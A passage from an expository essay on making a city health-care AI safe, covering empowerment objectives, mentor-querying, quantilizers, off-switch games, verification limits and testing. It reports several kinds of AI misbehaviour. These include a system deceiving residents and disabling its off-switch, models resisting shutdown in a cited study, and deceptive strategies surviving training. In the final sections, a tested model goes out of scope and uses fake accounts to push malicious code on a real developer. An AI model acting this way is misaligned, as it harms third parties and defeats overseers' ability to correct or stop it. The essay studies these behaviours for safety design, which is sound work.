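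*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives most of the formulas from explicit principles and gives the exact condition for protecting a person's last choice. If the sum uses 1/X^ξ instead of 1/X, a person with two options is protected from losing one, however much k others with two options each would gain, provided that k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For a city of one million, ξ would have to be about 20. But then doubling the options of someone who has two would count about a million times as much as doubling those of someone who has four, so the system would attend to almost nobody except the residents with the fewest options. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it as a kind of minimal individual right.

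By design, the method also doesn't always choose the action it rates best, because any measure of power will leave something out and maximising it fully could be dangerous. In the grid test, if the system estimated that one action was twice as bad as another, it would choose the worse one about one time in 33.

In the city, this slack would be far too large. Suppose each of the million residents has four options, so the sum is 250,000. A decision that permanently leaves one resident with a single option adds only 0.75 to that sum. With the grid test's setting of 5, the system would treat harming that resident and not harming them as almost equally good, and would choose the harm nearly half the time. Raising the setting to about a million would bring the chance back to one in 33. But the system would then maximise almost completely in decisions that affect the whole city, where the slack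 matters most.

Designers must also decide whom to include in the sum. Each person adds a negative amount to the reward, so a death would improve the system's score if it stopped counting residents who died, and a birth would lower the score if it added newborns. Designers could keep the dead in the sum as people with no choices left, but they would still have to decide how to treat births. Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties of this kind in very large settings.

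### What the system would be likely to do

Some of the predicted behaviour is what a council would want, such as asking residents to confirm their instructions in case they made a mistake. Suppose a resident gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time. Asking once for confirmation, and starting again if the answers don't match, raises the chance of the right action from 90% to 98.8%. Under the 2025 formula, the system would ask a patient resident for confirmation twice. Under the 2026 version, which also counts the time a successful exchange takes, it would ask once.

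The system has another reason to wait before taking an irreversible action, since the action ends the person's chance to change their mind. Heitzig and Potham expect the system to obey eventually, because people don't really have a choice if nobody ever carries it out. In their worked example, however, the system has no way to refuse and cares only about people's present power.

The answer is different for a system that gives weight to the future. In one example, the system must decide whether to give someone a pill that would put them in a permanent coma. If the person otherwise has about 100 options, the system hands over the pill only if the chance of their taking it at each step is below one in a million. That seems right for the pill, but a milder form of the same reasoning applies to any decision that permanently reduces a person's options, such as selling a home to move in with a daughter.

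The system would also limit how many options it offered, to avoid overwhelming people, but its formula can still favour choice too strongly. For example, someone might pick correctly 88% of the time between two options but only 60% of the time among six. Two options give them 0.63 bits of power and six give them 1.09, so the system would offer six. A 40% error rate may be acceptable when they are choosing lunch, but not when they are choosing medicines.

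More worryingly, the system may deceive people. In one example, two people each do best by leaving the work to the other, but if both leave it, both do badly. With accurate beliefs, one of them does the work and has a one-third chance of reaching their goal, while the other is certain to succeed. If the system convinces each that the other will do nothing, both do the work and each has a three-quarters chance. The sum in the reward formula, where lower is better, falls from 10 to about 3.6, so the system has a strong incentive to mislead them.

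Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether it is undesirable for the system to mislead people about each other, since it does so only when this increases total human power. That is hard to accept for a system running a city, because residents who can't trust what it tells them about each other would struggle to notice its mistakes or organise against them. Heitzig and Potham do suggest a possible remedy, penalising the system for any gap between what people believe about others and how those others are likely to behave.

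The system may also resist being switched off. It would usually leave a pause button working but disable a button that would destroy it, because destruction would end its help permanently. It might disable the pause button too if people could do very little without it. In one calculation, people have about 100 options with the system's help, and it disables both buttons only if they would have about one without it.

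That is reassuring only while people can manage without the system. The more residents depended on it, the stronger its reason to block the button would be. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even against people. It would then have a reason to keep residents able to cope without it.

### Whose power?

It matters a great deal whose power the system increases. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximise their own empowerment in larger simulated worlds. The agents gathered resources, changed their surroundings and, in the survival game Crafter, built a house. A city would not want its AI system to gain power at residents' expense.

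Even a system that increases one person's power can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid and trained the assistant to help only the user. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four sets of abilities, and recorded how often the bystander had less influence with this assistant than with one that acted at random.

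| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost influence: assistant maximised user's empowerment | Bystander lost influence: assistant inferred user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Sometimes the assistant blocked the bystander's way. In one layout, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box would not have helped the user.

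The paper's definition counts any loss of influence by bystanders, however small, so the percentages don't show how much they lost, and some of the cases could be due to chance. The measure also covered only the next three steps. The clearest result is the difference between the two objectives when the assistant had the most abilities, because both were tested on the same layouts.

One possible solution is to count both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in more layouts, including 106 where the original objective had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 and did not change significantly in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. In the city, the council would have to decide how to weigh residents against each other and against people outside the service, such as relatives who provide care.

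### Options are not welfare

Under a measure of power that treats all goals alike, a resident who can choose between four bad meals has 2 bits of power, and one who always gets a good meal has none. Few people would prefer the first arrangement, but the measure doesn't reflect this because it doesn't take into account what people want.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the system gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight. That would help with the meals, but it would also bring back some of the danger of acting on a wrong guess, which the approach was meant to avoid.

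People also give up options for good reasons. Myers and colleagues point out that a couple who have a child can no longer travel as freely, yet nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having one. Much of what people value, including marriage, a career or a promise to a friend, means giving up alternatives. A system that protects people's power to choose must therefore let them make lasting choices.

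The measure also depends heavily on the system's model of people. Suppose the model gives an elderly resident a 90% chance of successfully arranging each of four services through the system's app. The resident's power is then calculated as 1.70 bits. If they really succeed only half the time, their power is zero, but the system has no reason to bring back the telephone line they used to rely on. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which a flawed training process produces a convenient but wrong model. They call for independent attempts to break the approach.

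### The clinics again

The impact measure penalized closing the district clinics because the system itself would lose abilities. A measure of people's power instead depends on what each resident could still arrange.

Imagine ten residents, nine of whom have a car. Each can currently get four kinds of care. The central hospital would offer eight, but the resident without a car could get only telephone advice.

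| | Keep the clinics | Close the clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Options for each resident with a car | 4 | 8 |
| Options for the resident without a car | 4 | 1 |
| Total power in bits | 20 | 27 |
| Sum of 1/X (lower is better) | 2.5 | 2.13 |
| Sum of 1/X² (lower is better) | 0.63 | 1.14 |

Closing the clinics scores higher both when the bits are added up and under the 2025 formula, even though one resident loses every choice. The system keeps the clinics open only if ξ is above about 1.35. The impact penalty kept them open at any weight above 0.94, but it would also have done so if every resident had owned a car and nobody had lost anything.

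A power measure also gives the system a reason to look for improvements. If the system closed the clinics and provided transport for the tenth resident, everyone would have eight options and the sum of 1/X would fall to 1.25. An impact penalty would not reward this improvement.

A power measure, like an impact penalty, would have missed the cancers that followed the move to telephone check-ups, because residents would have seemed to have at least as many options as before.

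The council might do better to use power as a limit than as the goal. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that long-term human power never fall below its starting level, but warn that this may be impossible. The council could keep its existing scores and set a minimum level of power for each resident, so that the system could not reduce hospital days by stranding the resident who has no car. Residents would need to be able to waive their minimum when they wanted to give something up, so the system would have to ask them.

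## Does it help if the system asks first, holds back and can be stopped?

Asking residents before taking away an option is a simple form of caution. A system could also ask an expert when it is unsure, prefer ordinary actions to extreme ones, and let people switch it off. Designers can build in all these safeguards without working out everything people value. But somebody still has to know which actions are dangerous, or find out in time.

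### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms try many actions and keep the ones that work. Suppose the city's system learns this way, and each decision has a 99.9% chance of doing no permanent harm. The chance of making 1,000 decisions without such harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. After 5,000 decisions it is below 1%, and a system that serves a million people could make that many in a morning.

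The usual mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms don't rule out irreversible harm, because they concern averages. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent can satisfy these guarantees while making very harmful mistakes, as long as its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Other researchers judge an agent only by how well it does from its current situation. By that measure, an agent that has already ruined everything scores perfectly, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

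Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the difficulty as a "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent has one chance to choose between an action that leads to high rewards forever and one that leads to low rewards forever. However capable it is, it can't tell which is which without outside information.

### Asking a mentor

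In both papers, the agent gets that information from a mentor, which can be a person or a trusted system. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe, minus the agent's own chance. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error.

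The agent also has to apply what it learns in one case to others. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's choice in one situation is nearly as safe in a very similar one. If a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray can wait, a 3.1 mm spot can probably wait too.

Even with that assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of decisions the agent asks about shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

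Suppose patients come in 10,000 equally common kinds, each needing one of two treatments, and the right treatment for one kind reveals nothing about the others. The system makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. It has to guess for at least 9,000 kinds of patient, so it gets about 450,000 decisions wrong. If each wrong decision has a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of avoiding any catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

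That case is so bad because there is no pattern to learn. Plaut and colleagues' second theorem covers mentors whose choices follow a pattern that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Their agent predicts what the mentor would do and usually does it. It occasionally asks at random, which keeps wrong predictions rare. Before taking an action, it also asks if the situation is unlike any in which the mentor chose that action, which limits the damage from each wrong prediction. As the run gets longer, both its regret and the share of decisions it asks about approach zero.

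The 2025 paper extends this to a world in which actions change what happens next, sometimes permanently, and in which the agent must also do its job well. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point but acts separately, so an agent that does severe, permanent damage early on keeps falling further behind. The agent's average shortfall per step still approaches zero, and so does its rate of asking. Plaut and colleagues also bound the total amount of irreversible damage. For the city, this is more useful than a bound on the chance of a single catastrophe, because a health service carries on after one patient's death.

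These proofs show that an agent can, in principle, become safe and independent without trying every dangerous action itself. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs are a long way from a usable system. The agent must measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which no existing method can do, and must see everything relevant about the situation.

Progress may also be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the upper limit on the share of decisions the agent asks about shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of decisions. Leaving out constants, with one number per patient the limit reaches 1% after 100 million decisions. With ten numbers it takes 10⁴⁴ decisions, more than any city will ever make. The theorem doesn't guarantee faster progress, but the agent might need far fewer questions than the limit allows, especially if it started with good records.

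### When the mentor doesn't know either

The most important assumption is that the mentor knows which actions are safe. Regret measures only how much worse the agent does than the mentor. If each of the mentor's decisions has a 99.9% chance of being safe, an agent with no regret has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 decisions without permanent harm.

Suppose the system had asked the city's most experienced doctor before it moved check-ups to the telephone. All the evidence at the time favoured the change, so the doctor would have said yes. The system's regret would have been zero, but the same people would still have died of missed cancers.

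The cancer figures would not lead the algorithm to correct itself later, either, because it learns only from the mentor's answers and not from what happens to patients. The doctor might read the figures and start answering differently, but the proofs assume that the mentor's policy stays the same.

Plaut and colleagues say that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is no such person, it may be better not to build the system. This standard is sensible for a surgical robot, because surgeons know a lot about which cuts are fatal. It is hard to think of anyone who could meet it as the mentor of a system that manages a city's health care for ten years.

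Asking first still protects residents from harms that somebody already recognises. A district nurse could tell the system that a patient has no car, and a pharmacist could stop a dangerous prescription. The council could also appoint several mentors with different training and have the system wait when they disagree, so one mentor's mistake would not affect the whole city.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

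A system that can't ask about everything could at least avoid doing anything very unusual. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, proposed a design called a quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a machine that maximises its score.

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the decisions a human manager might make, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these decisions by score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random according to the same weights. This makes any decision at most 1/q times as likely as it was for the manager, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the manager's.

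Say that one in 100,000 of a human manager's decisions does permanent harm.

| Who decides | Highest possible rate of permanent harm | Lowest possible chance of none in 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |
| Quantilizer, top 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| Quantilizer, top 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 37% |
| Quantilizer, top 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 0.004% |

Choosing from the top 1% guarantees only 99.9% safety per decision, the same rate that was far too low for trial and error. The guarantee is useful for a few important decisions, but over long use the risk it allows adds up until it no longer offers any protection.

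The actual rate of harm may be much lower than the limit, because the quantilizer reaches the limit only if every harmful decision is among the top-scoring 1%. If harm is unrelated to the score, the rate stays at one in 100,000. But a faulty score can push harmful decisions towards the top. For instance, leaving a resident without transport may score well because it reduces days in hospital.

Repeated decisions cause another problem, because a series of ordinary plans can add up to a very unusual one. On the street described earlier, nurses started with eight hours a week for company and two for treatment, and only treatment counted. Suppose that one in a hundred of a manager's monthly plans moves an hour from company to treatment, and that these plans always score best. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% each month will choose such a plan every time, and after eight months no hours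 are left for company. The chance that the manager would do the same eight months running is one in 10¹⁶.

The council could instead apply the method to whole multi-year plans if it had a trustworthy distribution of such plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions and shows that computing the best policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The method relies on an assumption about how harms at different times relate, and slow harm may well violate it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the more basic questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would set an acceptable level of risk.

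*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee also requires a limit on how far the score can understate the true result. A nurse who stays for tea with a lonely resident may do a lot of good that neither of the council's scores counts, and a quantilizer may drop those visits. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, copying what people do gives the best guarantee.

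Carey also tested quantilizers on a simulated car, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Agents trained to maximise the score cheated on all three tasks. The pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. Quantilizers did better than these agents on every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot. They did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and in pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applied.

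### How hard to push

Marklund and colleagues, whose first theorem concerned how much information a safe score would need, have a more hopeful result about holding back. In their Theorem 3, the system starts by choosing evenly among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the world or about what people want. It then shifts its choices to maximise

λ × expected score − distance from the starting choices.

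The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and λ is the "optimization pressure". The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × score) and rescales the results so they add up to one.

Suppose the city has 1,000 plans that look equally good beforehand. Of these, 500 achieve nothing and have a score and a true value of 0. Another 499 help residents and have a score and a true value of 1. The last one exploits a loophole, so it scores 2 but has a true value of −20.

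| Pressure λ | Chance of choosing the loophole | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 1.08 | −1.05 |
| 10 | 97.8% | 1.98 | −19.5 |

A little pressure makes residents better off, but a lot is disastrous, a pattern Marklund and colleagues call "Goldilocks' Law". They prove that however little information a score can carry, some score combined with some pressure above zero does better than the starting policies. The only condition is that some of those policies may turn out to be better than others.

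The council can't learn from the theorem which score or pressure to use, or how large the gain would be. The average score in the table rises with each row, so a council that watched only the score would keep increasing the pressure. To find the right level, it would need a separate measure of how residents were doing.

Developers already hold systems back in similar ways, by keeping a language model close to the version they started from or by stopping its training early. Marklund and colleagues note that this also limits how much good the system can do.

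A system that stays close to a learned model of a person can still do things that person would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a system that must stay near a learned imitation of somebody trustworthy. The imitation gives a small probability to actions the real person would never take, and the system can make those actions more likely. Suppose a manager would never send a whole ward home at once, but a model trained on the manager's records gives it a one in 10,000 chance. A quantilizer that samples from the model's highest-scoring 1% of actions could then do it one time in 100. Training the model on more records reduces this problem only extremely slowly.

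### Letting people switch it off

If caution fails, people may still be able to stop the system. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues called a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four criteria. A corrigible system tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, does not try to manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

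A system with a goal may have a reason to resist shutdown, since it can rarely achieve anything while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) shows how uncertainty about what a human wants can remove that reason. In its model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and give the human the chance to switch it off. The robot's goal is whatever the human wants, but it isn't sure what that is.

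The earlier plan to close the district clinics, which is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8, fits this game. Switching off is worth 0, acting at once is worth 1 on average, and waiting for the council is worth 5 on average if the council stops the plan only when it would be bad. The system therefore has a good reason not to disable the switch.

But the reason weakens as the system becomes more confident.

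| System's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the council never errs | Council's error rate at which waiting stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 5.00 | 44% |
| 90% | 8.20 | 9.00 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.90 | 0.8% |
| 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 0% |

If a system is 99% sure, it gains by bypassing a council that is wrong more than about once in 125 decisions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result, that when the human isn't fully rational, a robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that when people make mistakes, a system with a good model of what they want can serve them better by not following every instruction literally.

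That is fine if the system's confidence is justified. With the telephone check-ups, all the evidence supported the wrong conclusion, so a well-informed system would have been very confident in it. A doctor who objected out of vague unease would have seemed mistaken.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting files that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. The user knows which version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code works on.

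| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best by allowing the code only on version 2.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the older code without permission and waits only with the newer code. So even an assistant that wants exactly what a perfectly rational user wants may bypass the switch.

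Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if the user has all the information it has, and never needs to wait if it has all the information the user has. When each has information the other lacks, telling the user more can make the assistant wait less. A system with a million health records has a lot of information that the council lacks, so the council can't assume that better reports will make the system easier to stop.

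Both games involve a single decision. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and at each step the AI either acts or asks. The AI learns from its rewards when asking is worthwhile, so its deference does not come from doubt about what people want. This could save a council many unnecessary questions, but whether the system lets people stop it then depends on the designers setting those rewards correctly.

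### How likely is resistance?

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that an agent maximising a single reward cannot meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria (five, by the paper's count) across a broad class of environments where it can shut itself down or tamper with its own reward. The result does not rule out an agent that is corrigible in many particular settings, or a design that works by using separate safety goals.

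Thorstad describes a 2026 study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three 2025 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

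Thorstad thinks this is weak evidence that dangerous systems would resist. The study used one harmless task, most of the lasting resistance came from one model, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad also questions a theorem by Elliott Thornley, which shows that under certain assumptions an agent will prevent its own shutdown if it expects better results from staying on. Thorstad argues that an agent that cares about people should treat an urgent shutdown request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous.

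This is a good reply for the disasters Thorstad has in mind, which threaten humanity's survival, but it is less convincing for slow harm. In that case, the council would probably have an ambiguous rise in one illness and a divided committee, so its request would be a much weaker signal.

Designers could instead train a system not to care how long it runs. Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way on small grids in 2026, and the results were nearly optimal by their own measures. Thorstad objects that the method wastes opportunities. On one grid, an agent can press a button to extend its run from two steps to five and collect an extra coin. An ordinary agent presses the button, while an agent trained this way presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run would bring. For the city, giving up some performance may be worthwhile if it makes the system easier to stop.

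### When stopping comes too late

Even a perfect off-switch only prevents further damage. Suppose that each year of telephone check-ups misses 1,000 cancers that doctors would once have caught early, and that each takes five years to come to light. If the council stops the calls after ten years, 5,000 of these cancers will have come to light, and another 5,000 people will be ill without knowing it. Switching the system off helps neither group, although a rapid screening programme might still save some of the second.

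Switching the system off may also do more harm than leaving it on. The example of closing the clinics gave switching off a value of zero, which assumes that the city would go back to how it was. But suppose that after ten years the city depends on the system, and switching it off is now worth −20. If the system then does something worth −8, a perfectly rational council will leave it running, because −8 is better than −20.

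Waiting for the council's decision is then worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−8), or 1, the same as acting without permission. The switch works and the council is free to use it, but it no longer protects anybody. A system could meet all of the corrigibility criteria, read narrowly, and still leave the city in this position, because the criteria require that programmers can turn it off but don't require that residents could cope afterwards.

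It would help if the council could stop only the telephone check-ups and send patients back to clinics. If this meant a loss of 2, the council would do it in the bad case, since −2 is better than −8. Waiting for the council's decision would then be worth ½ × 10 + ½ × (−2), or 4. To keep that option, the city would have to keep paying for clinic rooms it hardly used and for nurses to practise working without the system, even when the system seemed to be doing well.

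## What can be proved or tested before the system is used?

If the council might stop the system too late to prevent harm, it needs good evidence that the system is safe before switching it on. The most convincing evidence would be a mathematical proof that the system can never harm anyone. Some researchers cite a theorem from 1953 as a reason to think such a proof is impossible.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

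Rice's theorem applies to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as never cancelling a dialysis appointment. It shows that no single procedure can examine every possible program and always determine correctly whether it has that property.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They assume designers have already written a "judge", a function that labels any output acceptable or unacceptable for a given input. A perfect verifier would take the code of any AI model and report whether all its outputs are acceptable.

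Suppose a company sells such a verifier, and a programmer writes a booking program that contains a copy of it and runs that copy on the booking program's own code. The program cancels every dialysis appointment if the verifier reports that the program is safe, and books everything correctly if the verifier reports that it is unsafe. Either answer is therefore wrong, and the verifier also fails if it never answers.

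The formal proof uses the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can do this for every program. For any program M, we can write a second program that runs M and then cancels the appointments. The second program does harm only if M finishes, so a verifier that could always tell whether a program does harm would also solve the halting problem.

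The theorem therefore means that no general procedure can certify every program, but it is still possible to certify some particular programs. For example, a program that answers every request with the clinic's telephone number will never cancel an appointment, as anyone can confirm by reading its code. The booking program defeats the verifier because its author designed it to, but a developer who wants to pass can write a program that is easy to check.

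### Building a system that can be checked

Melo and colleagues draw the same conclusion. They propose starting from a small set of components with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties. This can produce infinitely many systems, all verified by construction.

They also describe a simpler design, in which the judge checks each output before the system releases it. If the judge rejects the output, the system gives a default answer that the judge is known to accept. The system then never gives an unacceptable output, though it may often give an unhelpful one. This is far more practical than checking every input in advance, because even a 40-character message is 320 bits, which allows about 10⁹⁶ possible messages, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

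The filter works only if the model always finishes, because the judge can't check an answer the model never produces. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always finishes, but an agent that keeps calling a model in a loop may not. Melo and colleagues would require every system to reach a final state within a fixed number of steps, and suggest allowing only about 32 final states so that specialists can study each one.

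A city's health service has no final state. The council could treat each day's bookings as a separate run that always finishes, but then the judge would approve one day at a time and could miss a slow decline, because each day can be acceptable on its own.

The bigger problem, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is writing the judge. A judge could use the city's records to check whether a booking would leave a resident without transport, but nobody knows how to write one that can identify which of today's bookings will leave residents sicker in ten years.

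*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues, in reply to Melo and colleagues, that a check on one finite system gives no information about what that system becomes after rewriting itself. The paper proves that no procedure can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next change. Adding a second AI to supervise the first doesn't help, because a supervisor capable enough to audit a fully general system would need auditing too.

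This result also concerns every possible system, whereas the council could forbid its own system to rewrite itself, or accept only changes that come with a new proof. Gumbau Mezquita regards such limits as sacrifices, since they make a system less general, slower or less exact. A city could reasonably accept that, because it needs the system to book nurses reliably and doesn't need it to be able to become any other kind of system.

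### The case against general guarantees

Großmann argues that even questions a computer can settle in principle may take far too long to answer. Checking simple properties of a common type of neural network is "NP-complete", so no known method is fast in every case. For one simplified version of the transformer, the problem is provably harder. Großmann also cites Ball and colleagues (2026), who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

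These are worst-case results, and Großmann accepts that they do not rule out success with restricted systems. Großmann still considers the worst case the right standard for anyone who wants a guarantee across all conditions, because such a guarantee must cover it. That seems correct, and it is also a reason for the council to ask for a narrower guarantee, such as one that no resident loses transport without a nurse's approval.

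Yao (2025) goes much further in *The Alignment Trap*, concluding that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible. The paper's proof that verification is hard assumes a system flexible enough to behave in any way on a large set of inputs. A developer who wanted to make checking easier would avoid building such a system.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), the most ambitious constructive proposal, argues that developers of sufficiently powerful or risky AI should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. It compares this requirement to the high safety standards the law already sets for critical infrastructure.

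The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that, in that world model, the system will meet the specification, or that its probability of failing to do so is no more than a stated limit. The verifier can reject any system that comes without a valid proof, even if some of those systems are safe, so Rice's theorem does not rule out the approach.

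Dalrymple and colleagues presented this approach as a research direction that could plausibly succeed. More than two years later, Großmann still discusses it as a proposal and objects that its guarantees depend on an accurate world model, which is a strong assumption in an open and changing environment.

The telephone check-ups show why this matters so much for people. Suppose 2,000 residents a year develop an early sign of a certain cancer, and the council's specification allows the system to miss up to 100 of them. If the world model assumes that 95% will mention the sign on the telephone, the predicted number of misses is 100, and the verifier correctly certifies the system. But if only half mention it, because the rest haven't noticed anything, the system misses 1,000, even though the proof is valid under the model's assumption.

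An engineer can load a steel beam until it breaks and use the result in a model of a bridge, but nobody can run a comparable test of how a lonely resident will respond to ten years of telephone calls. The available records also show how residents behaved when they visited clinics, an arrangement that the system is about to replace.

Proofs are more useful for rules about the system's own actions, such as never booking two patients into one slot or never approving a pair of drugs listed as dangerous together. These rules depend on the city's records and very little on psychology. Following them would prevent some serious accidents, so the council should want these proofs even though they do not show that residents will be better off.

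### Three million clean trials

Without a proof, the council could run the system many times and count the harms. If it counted none, that would support an upper limit on how often the system causes harm.

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of causing harm, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harm in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject therefore satisfies

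(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the council would need three million harm-free trials to rule out a rate of harm above one in a million.

Suppose the city's system makes 10,000 decisions a day.

| Trials without harm | Highest rate not ruled out | Harms a year at that rate |
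|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 36,500 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,650 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 37 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But a council that has run 3,000 trials without harm still can't rule out ten serious harms a day. If one harm occurs during testing, the council needs about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same limit of one in a million.

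The trials must also be independent, and software trials often aren't. Suppose the three million trials consist of 1,000 kinds of patient, each repeated 3,000 times. If the system treats patients of the same kind alike, the repeats add no evidence, so the council has only 1,000 useful trials and the limit is one in 333.

Trials must also resemble real use. If 1% of real decisions concern residents who never appear in the trials, perhaps because they speak a language the testers don't, the system could harm every one of them and still pass every trial. If the system is later updated, the earlier trials are evidence about the old version. Großmann adds that competitive pressure can gradually favour systems that perform better at the expense of alignment, so a rate of harm measured once may not last.

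Someone also has to recognise a harm when it happens. Reviewing three million trials at five minutes each would take an expert 250,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work. Testers therefore use other AI models to judge the results, or test only a few situations where the system seems most likely to fail.

### Testing how a model behaves

A behavioural evaluation puts a model in a chosen situation and records what it does. It can be very good at finding problems. In one such test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The model had internet access and ran without the cybersecurity safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it went outside the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment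 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

The model misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or about 21%, but with so few runs the true rate on this task could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 11% to 35%. The result is enough to show that the problem exists, but it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the testers chose a task that invited hacking. If the model had misbehaved in only one run in 1,000, the testers would have had about a 4% chance of seeing it in 43 runs.

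It is harder to find an aim that a system does not reveal. Auditors can question the system in many ways, read its written reasoning, study its internal workings and search its training data. Such an aim could also be hard to remove. Großmann cites a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive strategies survived several kinds of further training, including training meant to expose them.

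Auditors can test their methods by having colleagues train a model to pursue a bad aim and then trying to find that aim. This measures how often they find aims that people thought of planting, which may be easier to find than aims that arise by accident. For the city, an audit could show whether the system was trying to raise its satisfaction score in ways that harmed residents. An audit would be less useful for the telephone check-ups, where the system had no hidden aim.

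### Tests of support for human agency

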